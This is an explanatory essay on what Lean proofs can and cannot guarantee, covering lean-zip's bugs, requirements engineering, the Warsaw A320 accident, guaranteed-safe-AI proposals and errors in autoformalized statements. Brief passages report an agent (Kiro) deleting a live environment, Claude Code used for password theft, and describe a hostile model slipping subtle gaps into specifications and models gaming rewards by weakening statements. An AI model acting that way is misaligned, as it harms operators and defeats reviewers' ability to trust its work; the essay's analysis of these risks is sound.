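decompress(compress(*data*, *level*)) = *data*

for every compression level and any data smaller than 2³⁰ bytes, or one gibibyte. De Moura explains that the size limit was a by-product of how Claude constructed the proof. A later version of the theorem, which Lean presented in June, replaces it with a limit that the user chooses.

Something like `badSort` could satisfy this theorem. If both functions return their input unchanged, decompressing still gives back the original data, but nothing has become smaller. The theorem alone also doesn't guarantee that other programs can read the compressed files, which is one reason the tests mattered. It covers only data that lean-zip compressed, whereas an attacker would send a file made by hand.

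In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Kiran Gopinathan tested lean-zip, a program that comes with proofs. He removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know about the proofs, then asked Claude to attack the code. Over about 19 hours, Claude ran the program on more than 105 million inputs, most of them made by automatically mutating earlier ones. It found no memory errors in the code compiled from lean-zip's own Lean source, but did find two faults in parts the proofs didn't cover.

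One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without comparing the number with the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded content size of several exabytes crashed the program.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24 bytes, and it computed this sum with 64-bit numbers, which start again from 0 at 2⁶⁴. For the largest possible *n*,

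(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23,

which the computer stores as 23. The runtime therefore reserved about 23 bytes and then allowed the program to read a far larger amount of data into them. Attackers can often use such an overflow to take control of a program. The fault was in every version of Lean 4 at the time, and a fix was pending when Gopinathan published his account.

No theorem about lean-zip was false. The proofs describe what the Lean code computes, assuming the runtime executes it correctly. Projects can rely less on this assumption. Amazon, for example, uses Lean-verified code to add the random noise that protects personal data in statistics, and converts that code with a small separate tool instead of Lean's compiler.

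### What a proof-only system could do by itself

Writing a program and proving it correct can be a single theorem-proving task. In Lean, one type can describe a sorting program together with its proof:

```lean
def Sorter : Type :=
  { f : List Nat → List Nat //
    ∀ l, List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (f l) ∧ List.Perm (f l) l }
```

A specification can be written as a type whose objects are each a function paired with a proof that it meets the specification. A proof-only system can search for such a pair, such as a sorting function and its proof, without information about what the function is for. The operator has to require a function that Lean can run, because Lean's axiom of choice lets a prover establish that a function exists without giving a way to compute it.

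The system could also prove that a fast version of a program is equivalent to a slow, obvious one, as Morrison planned for lean-zip. De Moura recommends this as a general method, because the slow version then serves as the specification. When a program is wrong, the system could return an input that shows the error. The system couldn't have begun the lean-zip project, because that required reading C code and an English description of the format. Translators like Aeneas can turn existing Rust code into Lean mechanically, but someone still has to specify what the code should do.

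Code from an untrusted system carries a further risk, because many programs meet the same specification and the system chooses among them. An encryption function can always return the right answer but take slightly longer for some secret keys, which reveals information about the key to anyone who measures the delay. De Moura gives a similar example and points out that a proof can rule out such leaks if the specification covers timing. Lean helps with some other dangers, since a function of type `List Nat → List Nat` can't open files or send messages as long as the operator bans the features that let Lean code call outside programs.

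### What verified code protects

AI systems have become good at finding security holes. Tan cites Anthropic's claim that its model Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. A proof that a program never reads or writes outside its own memory rules out a whole class of such holes. The program's runtime may still need patching, as lean-zip's did, so Galois, which sells verification work, overstates the case in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* when it calls proof "the last patch you need".

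Verification is most useful in code that many other programs depend on. According to Lean's developers, Microsoft is verifying its cryptographic library SymCrypt, and Signal is working with them and Max Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust implementation. Verified isolation between programs, like that in the HACMS helicopter, could also help contain an AI system by removing the software faults it might use to escape.

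However, many attacks don't need a software fault. For example, a correct login program will let in an attacker who has stolen the right password. Tan describes a spying campaign in which, according to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group had Claude Code do 80–90% of the work, including stealing passwords.

Verified code also does not make a trained model behave well. In another of Tan's examples, Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which had access to a live system, deleted and recreated the environment to fix a routine problem, causing a 13-hour outage. Even perfect code would have carried out the same command. A proof that no agent could delete that environment would have prevented the outage, but someone would have had to think of the rule beforehand. Similarly, a verified program for running neural networks would execute a deceptive model exactly as its weights specify.

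Tegmark's plan to rewrite what a network has learned as ordinary code might avoid part of this problem. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he conjectures that as networks become more intelligent, a larger share of their knowledge can be extracted. Anything left in the network would still have no proof.

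## Why a specification needs knowledge of the world

A specification for sorting mentions only lists, so people can judge it without looking outside the computer. Software that can hurt someone usually controls something physical, and its specification is only as good as the designers' beliefs about how that thing behaves. In *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), Pamela Zave and the software engineer Michael Jackson showed how to keep those beliefs separate from the specification. Zave writes in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering* that the environment "is the only thing" when it comes to requirements.

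### Assumptions, specification and requirement

In one common notation, their scheme is

W, S ⊢ R.

- R is the requirement, which is what people want to be true in the world once the system is running.
- W is a set of assumptions about the world that should hold whatever the system does.
- S is the specification, which prescribes how the system behaves where it touches the world, for example at its sensors and switches.

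The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from W and S by proof alone. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes E instead of W and uses a lift as an example. With his numbers, the three parts could be:

- R: a rising car stops within a quarter of an inch of the floor.
- W: the floor's sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor switches off.
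- S: when the sensor comes on, the system switches off the motor.

The car stops at −8.25 + 8 = −0.25 inches, so R follows. If the brakes wear and the car rises 10 inches instead of 8, it stops 1.75 inches too high and someone may trip. The program still satisfies S and the proof is still valid, but W has become false.

A prover needs no knowledge of what a lift is to find this proof. If the designers had left the stopping distance out of W, it could also have produced a case where W and S hold and R fails. But it can't detect that the brakes are worn, or that the people who use the lift wanted something else.

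Jackson requires R to be provable from W and S (W, S ⊢ R), not just that "if W and S, then R" be true. That conditional might be true only because of a fact nobody wrote down, such as that nobody overloads the lift. A proof can't use a fact that isn't in W, so someone has to write it down, and others can then question it. Because the proof uses only what is written down, a system with no knowledge of the world can do the proving.

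Some requirements have no useful specification. Suppose the lift's owner wants it to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Jackson points out that no program can do this with ordinary lift equipment, because the buttons and sensors can't distinguish one passenger from another. The owner would have to change the equipment.

The words in W and R also have to refer to something. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary based on Zave and Jackson's paper, defines a designation as an informal description of what a basic formal term means in the environment. Jackson gives an example from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator was supposed to show the valve's position, but it showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. A prover treats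 a term such as `ValveShut` only as a name, so a proof about it is equally valid whether it stands for the valve's position or the electromagnet's current.

### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in a storm, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two people died. Jackson turned the accident into a well-known example, and the lecture slides *What are Requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) give a version of it.

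The example is about thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing by directing engine thrust forwards. They can be deadly in the air. One deployed during a Lauda Air flight in 1991, and all 223 people on board died. The software therefore has to work out whether the aircraft is on the ground. In the textbook version it uses the wheels:

- R: reverse thrust is available exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway.
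- W: the wheel sensors send pulses exactly when the wheels are turning, and the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- S: the system makes reverse thrust available exactly when the wheel sensors send pulses.

The proof takes one line of Lean:

```lean
theorem reverse_ok (available pulses turning onRunway : Prop)
    (s  : available ↔ pulses)
    (w1 : pulses ↔ turning)
    (w2 : turning ↔ onRunway) :
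    available ↔ onRunway := s.trans (w1.trans w2)
```

The symbol `↔` means "exactly when", and `trans` joins two such statements into one. On a wet runway, tyres can slide on a layer of water without turning (aquaplaning). Then `onRunway` is true, but `turning`, `pulses` and `available` are all false, so the pilot has no reverse thrust. The hypotheses `s` and `w1` still hold, but `w2` doesn't. The theorem is still correct because it only covers cases where all three hypotheses hold.

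The real A320 worked differently. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives a separate condition for each way of slowing down:

| Device | Condition for it to work | At Warsaw |
|---|---|---|
| Thrust reversers | The struts of both main landing gears are compressed, each by a load of at least 6,300 kg | Locked for 9 seconds after the right gear touched down |
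| Ground spoilers, panels that reduce the wings' lift | Both struts are compressed, or the wheels on both sides are turning at more than 72 knots | Locked for the same 9 seconds |
| Wheel brakes | The wheels on both sides are turning fast enough | Began to work about 4 seconds after the left gear touched down |

The reversers therefore didn't depend on the wheels. Replacing the two wheel assumptions with "both struts are compressed exactly when the aircraft is on the runway" and having S use the struts corrects the example. The proof is then even shorter, and W was still false at Warsaw, but for a different reason.

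Other pilots had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew approached about 20 knots faster than normal. The tailwind at touchdown was about 18 knots, above the limit of 10, and the crew had tilted the aircraft to the right against a crosswind. The right gear touched down 770 metres along the runway. The wings were still producing too much lift for the aircraft's weight to compress both struts, and the left gear didn't register the landing until the 1,525-metre mark. The aircraft left the end of the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots. The commission estimated that the aircraft would have needed about 310 more metres to stop, less than half of the 755 metres it covered while the reversers and spoilers were locked.

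Water did play a part. The tyres were probably aquaplaning from the start, and the wheel brakes worked only if the wheels were turning, so the textbook version fits the brakes better than the reversers. The commission gave the crew's decisions as the cause, and added that the design of the braking systems and gaps in the operating manual had affected what the crew did.

The corrected example also shows how much depends on the wording of R. Easterbrook's requirement is that reverse thrust "shall only be enabled when the aircraft is moving on the runway". The A320 met this requirement at Warsaw, since the reversers never deployed in the air. An aircraft that never allows reverse thrust would meet it too. The pilots also needed reverse thrust to be available on the ground, and the two halves of the requirement rely on different halves of W:

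- To keep the reversers locked in the air, compressed struts must mean that the aircraft is on the runway.
- To make them available on the ground, being on the runway must mean that the struts are compressed.

Only the latter assumption failed. The commission recommended that Airbus consider letting pilots override the lock in an emergency. An override would remove the need for that assumption, but the first half of the requirement would then depend on a new assumption that no pilot uses the override in the air. A prover could work out which assumptions each design needs, but not determine which of them is more likely to fail.

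Formal methods can also help find problems in the description of a system. Peter Ladkin rewrote the crew manual's account of the A320's brakes in a formal notation, which helped him find ambiguities and gaps. A proof-only system could find some of these, for example by showing that a description allows two different behaviours in the same situation. But someone has to know about aircraft to see that a fast landing on one wheel might leave a strut uncompressed.

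### The limits of correctness

Brian Cantwell Smith made the general argument in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). The paper describes a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The station's radar had detected the rising moon, which its designers hadn't allowed for.

Smith argues that a computer acts on the basis of a model of the world, and every model leaves things out. Logicians have a good theory of how a program relates to a model, but no theory of how the model relates to the world. A proof of correctness therefore shows only that two descriptions, the program and its specification, agree. For example, if the specification for a missile-warning system leaves out the moon, a program can meet that specification and still report the moon as incoming missiles.

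The philosopher James Fetzer goes further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He accepts that an algorithm is a mathematical object and that we can prove things about it. But a running program is a physical process, and only observation can show whether a particular chip adds correctly. He concludes that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee how programs perform is "not even a theoretical possibility".

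Smith's main worry is the world outside the computer, whereas Fetzer's argument applies to the computer as well. Easterbrook's slides treat the computer as a separate check, that the program running on a particular computer satisfies the specification. If P is the program and M is a set of assumptions about the machine, a complete argument has two steps:

M, P ⊢ S and W, S ⊢ R, so M, W, P ⊢ R.

Fetzer's article angered many people in the field. Ten researchers signed a letter to the journal accusing him of misrepresenting the aims and practice of verification. Fetzer's critics mainly answered that people who verify programs already know that a proof is about a model. They use proofs to remove one large source of errors, and they also test the machine.

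Both sides are right about this, and the useful question is how often M and W turn out to be false. M has usually held. Jackson explains that one can treat a computer as a formal system for practical purposes, because engineers have carefully built it to behave as its manual describes. Tests have found no errors in the verified parts of CompCert, which is consistent with this. M does sometimes fail, as with the fault in the Lean runtime beneath lean-zip, but many people use the same machine, so a fault that one person finds can be fixed for everyone.

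W, the knowledge of the world, is harder because it covers things like weather and passengers, which nobody designed to fit a written description. Jackson writes that any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes writing W down and making it part of the safety argument for an AI system. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

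The terms can be confusing because a "safety specification" here is about effects in the world, so it corresponds to R, not S.

| Component | In the scheme | What a proof-only system can do | What it can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | W | Derive consequences and look for contradictions | Whether W is true |
| Safety specification | R | Look for a proof that no system could meet it, or that a useless one does | Whether R is what people want |
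| Verifier | The proof that R follows | Find the proof, which a kernel then checks | – |

Searching for contradictions is useful because two engineers may contribute incompatible assumptions to a large world model W, and every requirement then follows from W, including "no accident ever happens". A prover that derives `False` from W has found a serious mistake. If it doesn't derive `False`, W may still be contradictory or untrue.

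A proof-only system could also write the controller, much as it could find a sorting program together with its proof, so it has a large role once W and R exist. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme funds work on this approach. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 statement of the programme's aims, Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and check carefully.

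### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson made the most detailed case against this plan in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a guarantee about the physical world can never be as strong as a theorem, because physical models are approximations and nobody can measure the starting conditions precisely enough. He thinks the most worrying threats from AI, such as those that work through living organisms or human society, are much too complex to model. He also objects that a proof about a physical device, unlike a proof in mathematics, isn't enough by itself, because anyone who receives it still has to inspect the device to make sure that the proof describes it.

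Supporters accept that their guarantees hold only relative to a model, but a model can be useful without being precise, because engineers can choose assumptions cautious enough to be true. For example, they could allow for wear in the lift by assuming in W only that the car rises between 6 and 9 inches after the motor switches off. It then stops somewhere between 2.25 inches below the floor and 0.75 inches above it. This W is much more likely to stay true, but it implies only a weaker R than the original, with a tolerance of 2.25 inches. In a system with many parts, such margins add up, and the guarantee may become too weak to be useful.

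Another reply is to limit the domain. Ammann lists uses such as balancing an electricity grid, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials. An AI system used for one of these tasks has a limited set of actions, and experts already have models of what those actions do.

Supporters also aim for bounds on the probability of harm instead of certainty. Suppose a warehouse holds 10 crates of a drug, and W says that each day the stock either goes up by one crate, with probability 0.6, or down by one. (The example ignores limits on space.) To bound the chance that the warehouse ever runs out, let *x* be the number of crates and define

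*B*(*x*) = (2/3)ˣ.

*B* is 1 when the warehouse is empty and smaller when there is more stock. Its expected value tomorrow is the same as its value today:

0.6 · (2/3)ˣ⁺¹ + 0.4 · (2/3)ˣ⁻¹ = (0.4 + 0.6) · (2/3)ˣ = (2/3)ˣ.

If a quantity is never negative and its expected value never rises, the probability that it ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value. The chance of running out is therefore at most (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. *B* is a certificate because anyone can check the equation, even though *B* may be hard to find. Mathematicians call a function like *B* a supermartingale, and Ammann includes related functions among the certificates that the programme's tools are meant to handle.

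If the real probability of a delivery is 0.55, the chance of running out is about 13%. If it is 0.5, the warehouse is certain to run out eventually. The proof of 1.7% is valid in all three cases, so a probabilistic guarantee depends on W as much as an absolute one does. We could instead define W so that the probability is at least 0.55 and may change from day to day. A similar certificate then gives a bound of 13%, and this assumption is more likely to hold in the real world.

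A simple inequality limits what proofs can achieve here:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm, if W is true) + P(W is false).

If a prover reduces the first term to one in a million but the engineers are only 99% sure of W, the bound on the total is still slightly above 1%, and better proofs can't shrink the second term.

Monitoring can help with that term. Ammann proposes checking at run time whether new observations are consistent with the world model. In the Warsaw landing, the data for such a check were available before touchdown. The manual's landing distances covered tailwinds of up to 10 knots, the aircraft's recorder showed 25 knots during the approach, and the cockpit displays also showed the wind. A program that compared the tailwind with the limit would have detected that W was false while the crew could still abandon the landing and go round again. Monitoring works less well when the world model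 omits something that the sensors don't measure, or when nobody can undo the action.

Portability, which Dickson raised, is still one of the programme's unsolved problems, as Ammann notes. People who didn't produce a proof need good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in front of them.

On the evidence so far, Dickson seems right about a general AI system operating freely in the world, and the supporters seem right about a controller with one job. The programme's initial focus on cybersecurity, where W mostly describes machines that people designed, fits this reading. The programme plans to move on to physical systems as the tools improve.

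### "The AI does not harm people"

This requirement is hard to write even in a narrow domain. Suppose an AI system controls a hospital's hot water, and its designers take harm to mean scalding. R is that nobody gets scalded, S is that the tank never exceeds 43 °C, and W is that water at 43 °C doesn't scald and doesn't get hotter in the pipes. W is reasonable, and R follows from S and W. But *Legionella* bacteria, which can cause a fatal lung disease, grow well in lukewarm water, so hospitals usually keep the tank much hotter and mix in cold water near the tap. The mistake is in R, which leaves out a harm the hospital wanted to avoid, and a prover with no information about bacteria can't detect the omission.

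For a general chatbot, the first difficulty is that S can only restrict what the system writes, given what it has read. A message explaining which two cleaning products give off a poisonous gas when mixed protects most readers but helps a few to hurt someone. The chatbot often can't tell these readers apart, just as Jackson's lift can't tell which passenger got out. When it can't, no rule about messages can both prevent the harm and keep the benefit. The designers can give the system more information about its users, let it say less, or accept a weaker R.

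The most drastic specification is that the system writes nothing. Whether this is safe depends on how the requirement treats people who would have benefited from a warning. Ammann suggests limiting how much more likely a harmful outcome can be than if the system did nothing, which makes silence safe by definition. But checking this limit requires enough knowledge of the world to predict two futures, one with the system's message and one without it, and people can observe only one of them.

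The word "harm" also needs a designation. Jackson advises building formal descriptions only from terms that people can recognize reliably. "A patient received more than 10 units of insulin within an hour" meets this standard, whereas "the conversation made the user too dependent on the chatbot" doesn't. Designers who follow this advice can prove something definite about a few kinds of harm, but the proof won't cover the rest.

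### Properties that need no model of the world

Some properties avoid these problems because they are about the program itself. The clearest cases are purely mathematical, such as whether a function sorts every list, or whether a neural network as written gives the same answer throughout a box of inputs. These properties don't depend on any facts about the world. W becomes necessary when someone uses the result, for example to claim that the box contains every picture of a stop sign that a car will encounter.

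Memory safety comes close to this. A program is memory-safe if it only reads and writes memory that belongs to it. This requirement concerns only the computer, so R and S are the same and W can be empty. Fetzer's M is still necessary, because the hardware has to store what the program writes. In 2014, researchers showed that on many memory chips, reading the same row over and over could flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect known as Rowhammer. A program could therefore change memory that it never wrote to. M has few such exceptions, though, and engineers can study them in a laboratory.

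Information flow is a harder case. A program keeps a secret if its visible output doesn't depend on it. If *f*(*s*, *p*) is what an outsider sees when the secret is *s* and the public input is *p*, the condition is

*f*(*s*₁, *p*) = *f*(*s*₂, *p*) for all secrets *s*₁ and *s*₂ and every public input *p*.

A prover can work with this as it stands, but someone has to decide what *f* includes. (No password check meets the condition, since it has to reveal whether a guess is right, so people must also decide which leaks to allow.)

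Suppose a program compares a guess with an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first mismatch. Its answers reveal only whether each guess is right, and there are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possible passwords. But the program takes slightly longer for each correct letter at the start, so an attacker who can measure the time can find the letters one by one in at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses. If the specification covers only the answers, a valid proof that the program reveals nothing else doesn't make the password safe, because the specification assumes that outsiders can't measure time.

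In Easterbrook's other example, the goal R is that only authorized people can use a database, and the specification S is that the system asks for a password. R follows from S only if W, our knowledge of the world, includes the assumption that authorized people never share their passwords. Easterbrook's diagram of a similar system includes passwords written on sticky notes.

| Property | What people have to assume |
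|---|---|
| A function sorts every list | Nothing about the world |
| A program is memory-safe | The hardware and runtime work as described |
| A program keeps a secret | The same, and a complete list of what outsiders can observe |
| Only authorized people use a database | The same, and that people look after their passwords |
| An AI system doesn't harm people | How its outputs affect people, and what counts as harm |

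A property therefore needs W if it mentions an observer or anything else outside the machine, as the containment of an AI system does. A prover can show that a program sends data only through an approved channel, but someone has to list the channels that exist, and Alice's list in Yudkowsky's dialogue left out the currents in the transistors.

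## Writing and testing specifications with machine help

People have to supply the knowledge of the world that a specification needs, but general models can translate their plain description into Lean, and a proof-only system can test the result.

### From plain language to Lean

In autoformalization, a model reads an informal claim, looks for matching definitions in Lean's library and writes a formal statement. It has to settle details the text leaves open, such as whether a number can be a fraction or whether "every *n*" includes zero. If the statement doesn't compile, Lean returns an error message and the model tries again. A statement that compiles is well formed but may not mean the same thing as the original.

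Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, give a small example. A model has to formalize "3/2 = 1.5" and forgets to specify the type of number. Lean then assumes natural numbers, for which division rounds down, and the model ends up with this:

```lean
example : 3 / 2 = 1 := rfl
```

The proof, `rfl`, works because both sides compute to the same value. Division that rounds down is often useful, and the Lean code for *Parity of k-differentials in genus zero and one* (2026) uses it to express a formula that rounds down. The kernel can't check which kind of division someone wanted, because it receives only the formal statement and the proof. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a separate judge to decide whether a translation adds or drops conditions.

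*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements that Google DeepMind maintains. Contributors have fixed 291 statements that didn't match their intended meaning. In 252 cases the mistake was in the translation into Lean. One definition was supposed to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but it also required the coefficients above the polynomial's degree to be odd. Those are all 0, so no polynomial met the definition.

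Another 23 errors came from conventions that the original text didn't spell out. For example, the mathematician Ben Green asked a question about sets of numbers up to *N* and meant it only for large *N*, but the Lean version covered every *N*. In the other 16 cases the original text was wrong, so even a perfect translation would have been wrong.

### Valid proofs of the wrong problem

In November 2025, Harmonic's Aristotle proved Erdős problem 124, which is about writing whole numbers as sums of powers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, confirmed in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion thread started by Anh Nguyễn, that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question. But Erdős had asked two versions, and the proof did not appear to address the harder one, from a 1996 paper. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version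 and miswritten it a year later.

Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao explaining that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem follow from a known result. The Lean statement also had an unintended extra hypothesis. According to *Formal Conjectures*, this did no harm because Aristotle's proof didn't use it.

Problem 57 on Green's list of open problems asks whether two spaces of functions are the same. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that AlphaProof Nexus solved a version about real-valued functions. The proof was valid, but Green then told them that he had meant complex-valued functions, which only he could have told them. The system couldn't immediately solve that version. Numerical calculations then suggested a counterexample in a group with three elements. The researchers wrote a Lean statement saying that this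 example disproves the conjecture, and Nexus proved it.

### How often translations are wrong

Human review doesn't catch every error. *Formal Conjectures* reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen statements, none of them open problems, from a collection where people with relevant expertise must review every contribution. At least 14 didn't match their source. Seven had a slightly different meaning but were at least as hard to prove, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. The weaker statements are the most dangerous because a prover may succeed, and then nobody has a reason to look for a mistake.

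Unreviewed translations of research mathematics do much worse. Jana and colleagues cite a benchmark called ShadowBench, on which the best AI agent's statements compiled for 61.8% of the problems but had the right meaning for only 11.2%. If every correct statement compiled, fewer than one in five compiled statements were correct.

Jana and colleagues also tested systems on 771 theorems and proofs that had no public Lean version. Their own system, AIProver, can work alone or as an add-on to a coding tool.

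| System | Translations with the right meaning |
|---|---|
| Leanstral 1.5, the open model behind AIProver | 15.7% |
| Aristotle | 18.4% |
| AIProver alone | 36.7% |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | 34.1% |
| Claude Code | 41.9% |
| Codex with AIProver | 62.4% |
| Claude Code with AIProver | 79.8% |

Leanstral and AIProver got credit for a theorem if at least one of four attempts was right. Some failures may be unfinished proofs rather than mistranslations, so these figures don't measure translation alone. But they show that coding tools built on general models did better than Aristotle, a specialized prover, and that the right support can nearly double those tools' success rate.

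The risk of mistranslation also depends on the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026) argues that this risk is fairly low for conjectures about integer sequences, because they mostly involve integers and elementary operations rather than long chains of definitions.

All these figures are for mathematical statements. Program specifications may be easier to translate when they concern only lists and numbers, and harder when they start from a vague request. Published benchmarks of verified code also contain mistakes, such as the VERINA statements that Harmonic refuted.

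Researchers judge a translation into Lean by comparing it with either the original text or a reference version in Lean. A person or a model can compare it with the original text, but a model may repeat the translator's misunderstanding. To compare it with the reference version, a prover can try to show that the two formal statements are equivalent. A strong prover can make this test useless, because if it can prove both statements, it can also prove that each implies the other, even if one is "2 + 2 = 4" and the other is Fermat's Last Theorem. The test therefore has to limit the proof to short, direct steps.

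Program specifications don't have this problem. The claim to prove is that every program that meets one version also meets the other, and a single program that meets only one disproves it.

### Tests that need no knowledge of the world

Suppose an insulin pump measures a patient's glucose level *g* once an hour and then gives a dose of *d*(*g*) units. An engineer writes three rules, with invented numbers:

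1. The dose is never more than 5 units.
2. If *g* is below 70, the dose is 0.
3. If *g* is above 180, the dose is at least 1 unit.

A proof-only system can test these rules without being told what insulin is.

It can show that a specification is contradictory. Suppose a colleague adds a rule that the dose must be at least (*g* − 100)/50 whenever *g* is above 180. At *g* = 400 this requires 6 units, which the first rule forbids. In Lean, with doses in whole units, the proof is:

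```lean
theorem no_pump (d : Nat → Nat)
    (cap : ∀ g, d g ≤ 5)
    (scale : ∀ g, 180 < g → g ≤ 50 * d g + 100) : False := by
  have h1 := cap 400
  have h2 := scale 400 (by omega)
  omega
```

The hypothesis `scale` is the colleague's rule, rearranged to avoid division. The tactic `omega` does arithmetic with whole numbers.

A mathematics-only AI system can show that a rule in a specification is trivial. Suppose a pump's first rule forbids doses of more than 5 units. A second rule, "If the dose is more than 5 units, sound an alarm," then adds no protection, though it looks like a safeguard. Any pump that obeys the first rule also obeys the second, even if it has no alarm.

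Erdős problem 728 had a similar fault. The original problem was to find numbers *a*, *b* and *n* such that *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)! and *a* + *b* exceeds *n* by more than a multiple of log *n*. Both *a* and *b* also had to be larger than ε*n*. If ε is below 1, *a* = *b* = *n* is a solution for large *n*, because both products are then *n*!*n*! and *a* + *b* = 2*n* is large enough. The corrected version also limits how large *a* + *b* can be. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes a proof by GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle of a result with both a lower and an upper limit on *a* + *b*.

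A prover can also find a program that meets the specification in an unwanted way, like the sorting program that returned an empty list. One way to find such a program is to ask for the most extreme behavior the specification allows. The pump that gives the most insulin under the three rules delivers 5 units whenever *g* is 70 or more. The pump that gives the least insulin delivers none when *g* is 180 or less and 1 unit when it is higher, even at 600. Anyone who knows about diabetes would reject both.

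A mathematics-only AI system can derive consequences of a specification for people to read. For example, the first rule allows the pump to give 24 × 5 = 120 units in a day. A doctor who sees this number might ask for a daily limit of 60.

Finally, the prover can compare two versions of a specification. Suppose one engineer takes "60 units a day" to mean a calendar day, and another takes it to mean any 24 hours. The prover can show that the second version implies the first, but that the first doesn't imply the second. A pump that gives 5 units every hour from noon to noon the next day gives 60 units on each calendar day, which is within the first limit, but 120 units in 24 hours.

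Developers already use provers in this way. *Formal Conjectures* reports that AlphaProof runs on new submissions before anyone merges them, and that provers regularly try to prove or disprove statements throughout the collection. People inspect each resulting proof or disproof, and mostly find badly translated statements. The collection also contains 2,144 small test statements. If someone can disprove an easy case that ought to hold, a definition is probably wrong.

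Tsoukalas and colleagues required such tests for the integer sequences. Nexus had to prove that the Lean definition gave the right first few terms before attempting a conjecture. This would catch, for example, a definition that started counting at 0 instead of 1, but not one that first went wrong at the hundredth term.

### What these tests miss

None of these tests would reveal that the pump's specification is missing a requirement to account for recent doses. The rules consider only the current glucose level, but insulin stays active for several hours, so a safe dose also depends on how much the patient has recently received. The prover could show that two pumps with different dosing histories obey the same rules, but it couldn't determine that the difference in history matters.

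A prover also cannot determine whether an assumption is true. If the specification treats the sensor's reading as the patient's current glucose level, every proof will rely on that assumption, even though sensors under the skin lag by several minutes. In the scheme W, S ⊢ R, this mistake is in W.

A prover also can't tell which of two consistent readings of a problem its author meant. It can prove that the readings differ, but someone else has to choose between them. For example, part of Erdős problem 741 asks whether one can split any set of numbers whose sums have positive density into two parts that each have the same property. Density is roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to a set, but this share may keep rising and falling as one counts higher. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that the answer is no if "density" requires the share to approach a single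 value, and yes for upper density, which measures the share's long-run peaks. The question is still open for lower density, which measures its long-run low points.

The choice is easier for the pump, since a doctor would presumably want the limit to cover any 24-hour period. That judgement still depends on knowing what insulin does.

### When a general model writes the specification

A general model was trained on text about insulin and sensors, so it may detect problems that the prover can't, which is a good reason to let it help with the specification. But using it also brings back the knowledge of the world that the operator kept out of the prover, at the step where errors are hardest to detect. The kernel rejects a bad proof but can't tell when a specification is subtly too weak, and a valid proof then makes that specification look more trustworthy.

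*An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes an honest mistake of this kind. Its author had GPT-5.6 Sol spend eight days formalizing almost the whole paper. On the second day, the formalization exposed gaps in the original arguments that several independent AI reviews had missed, and the model repaired them. But a later comparison with the manuscript showed that two branches of the main theorem still depended on extra hypotheses that the model hadn't derived from the paper's assumptions. Lean helped check the argument, but somebody still had to compare the formal theorem with the paper.

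A model with hostile aims could introduce such a gap deliberately. For example, it could choose the calendar-day limit for the pump, and the choice would look like an ordinary misunderstanding. Bob saw the same danger in letting the sealed prover suggest theorems, but a general model can also predict which mistakes people will overlook.

Training can encourage the same behaviour without any hostile aim. Jana and colleagues point out that developers train most such models only on whether Lean accepts the proof, so a valid proof of the wrong theorem counts as a success. If the same model writes the statement and the proof, it can earn rewards by making the statement easier. They try to prevent this by giving 0.30 points for a complete proof of the wrong theorem and 0.50 for an unfinished proof of the right one, but this only works if the judge recognizes the right theorem.

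### Who should write it

A person can write the formal statement. Someone who knows the subject can decide what an ambiguous phrase means before there is a proof that could influence the choice. Rute (2025) points out in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* that Comparator relies on a statement from this kind of trusted party. OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations used the statement from DeepMind's collection, changing only technical details such as notation. This is much better evidence than a statement that OpenAI wrote alongside its proof.

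But few people know both Lean and the subject well enough, and a new program has no public statement that experts have already examined. In the thread Rute started, Timothy Chow says the average referee already finds it very hard to confirm that a Lean theorem matches an ordinary lemma in a preprint.

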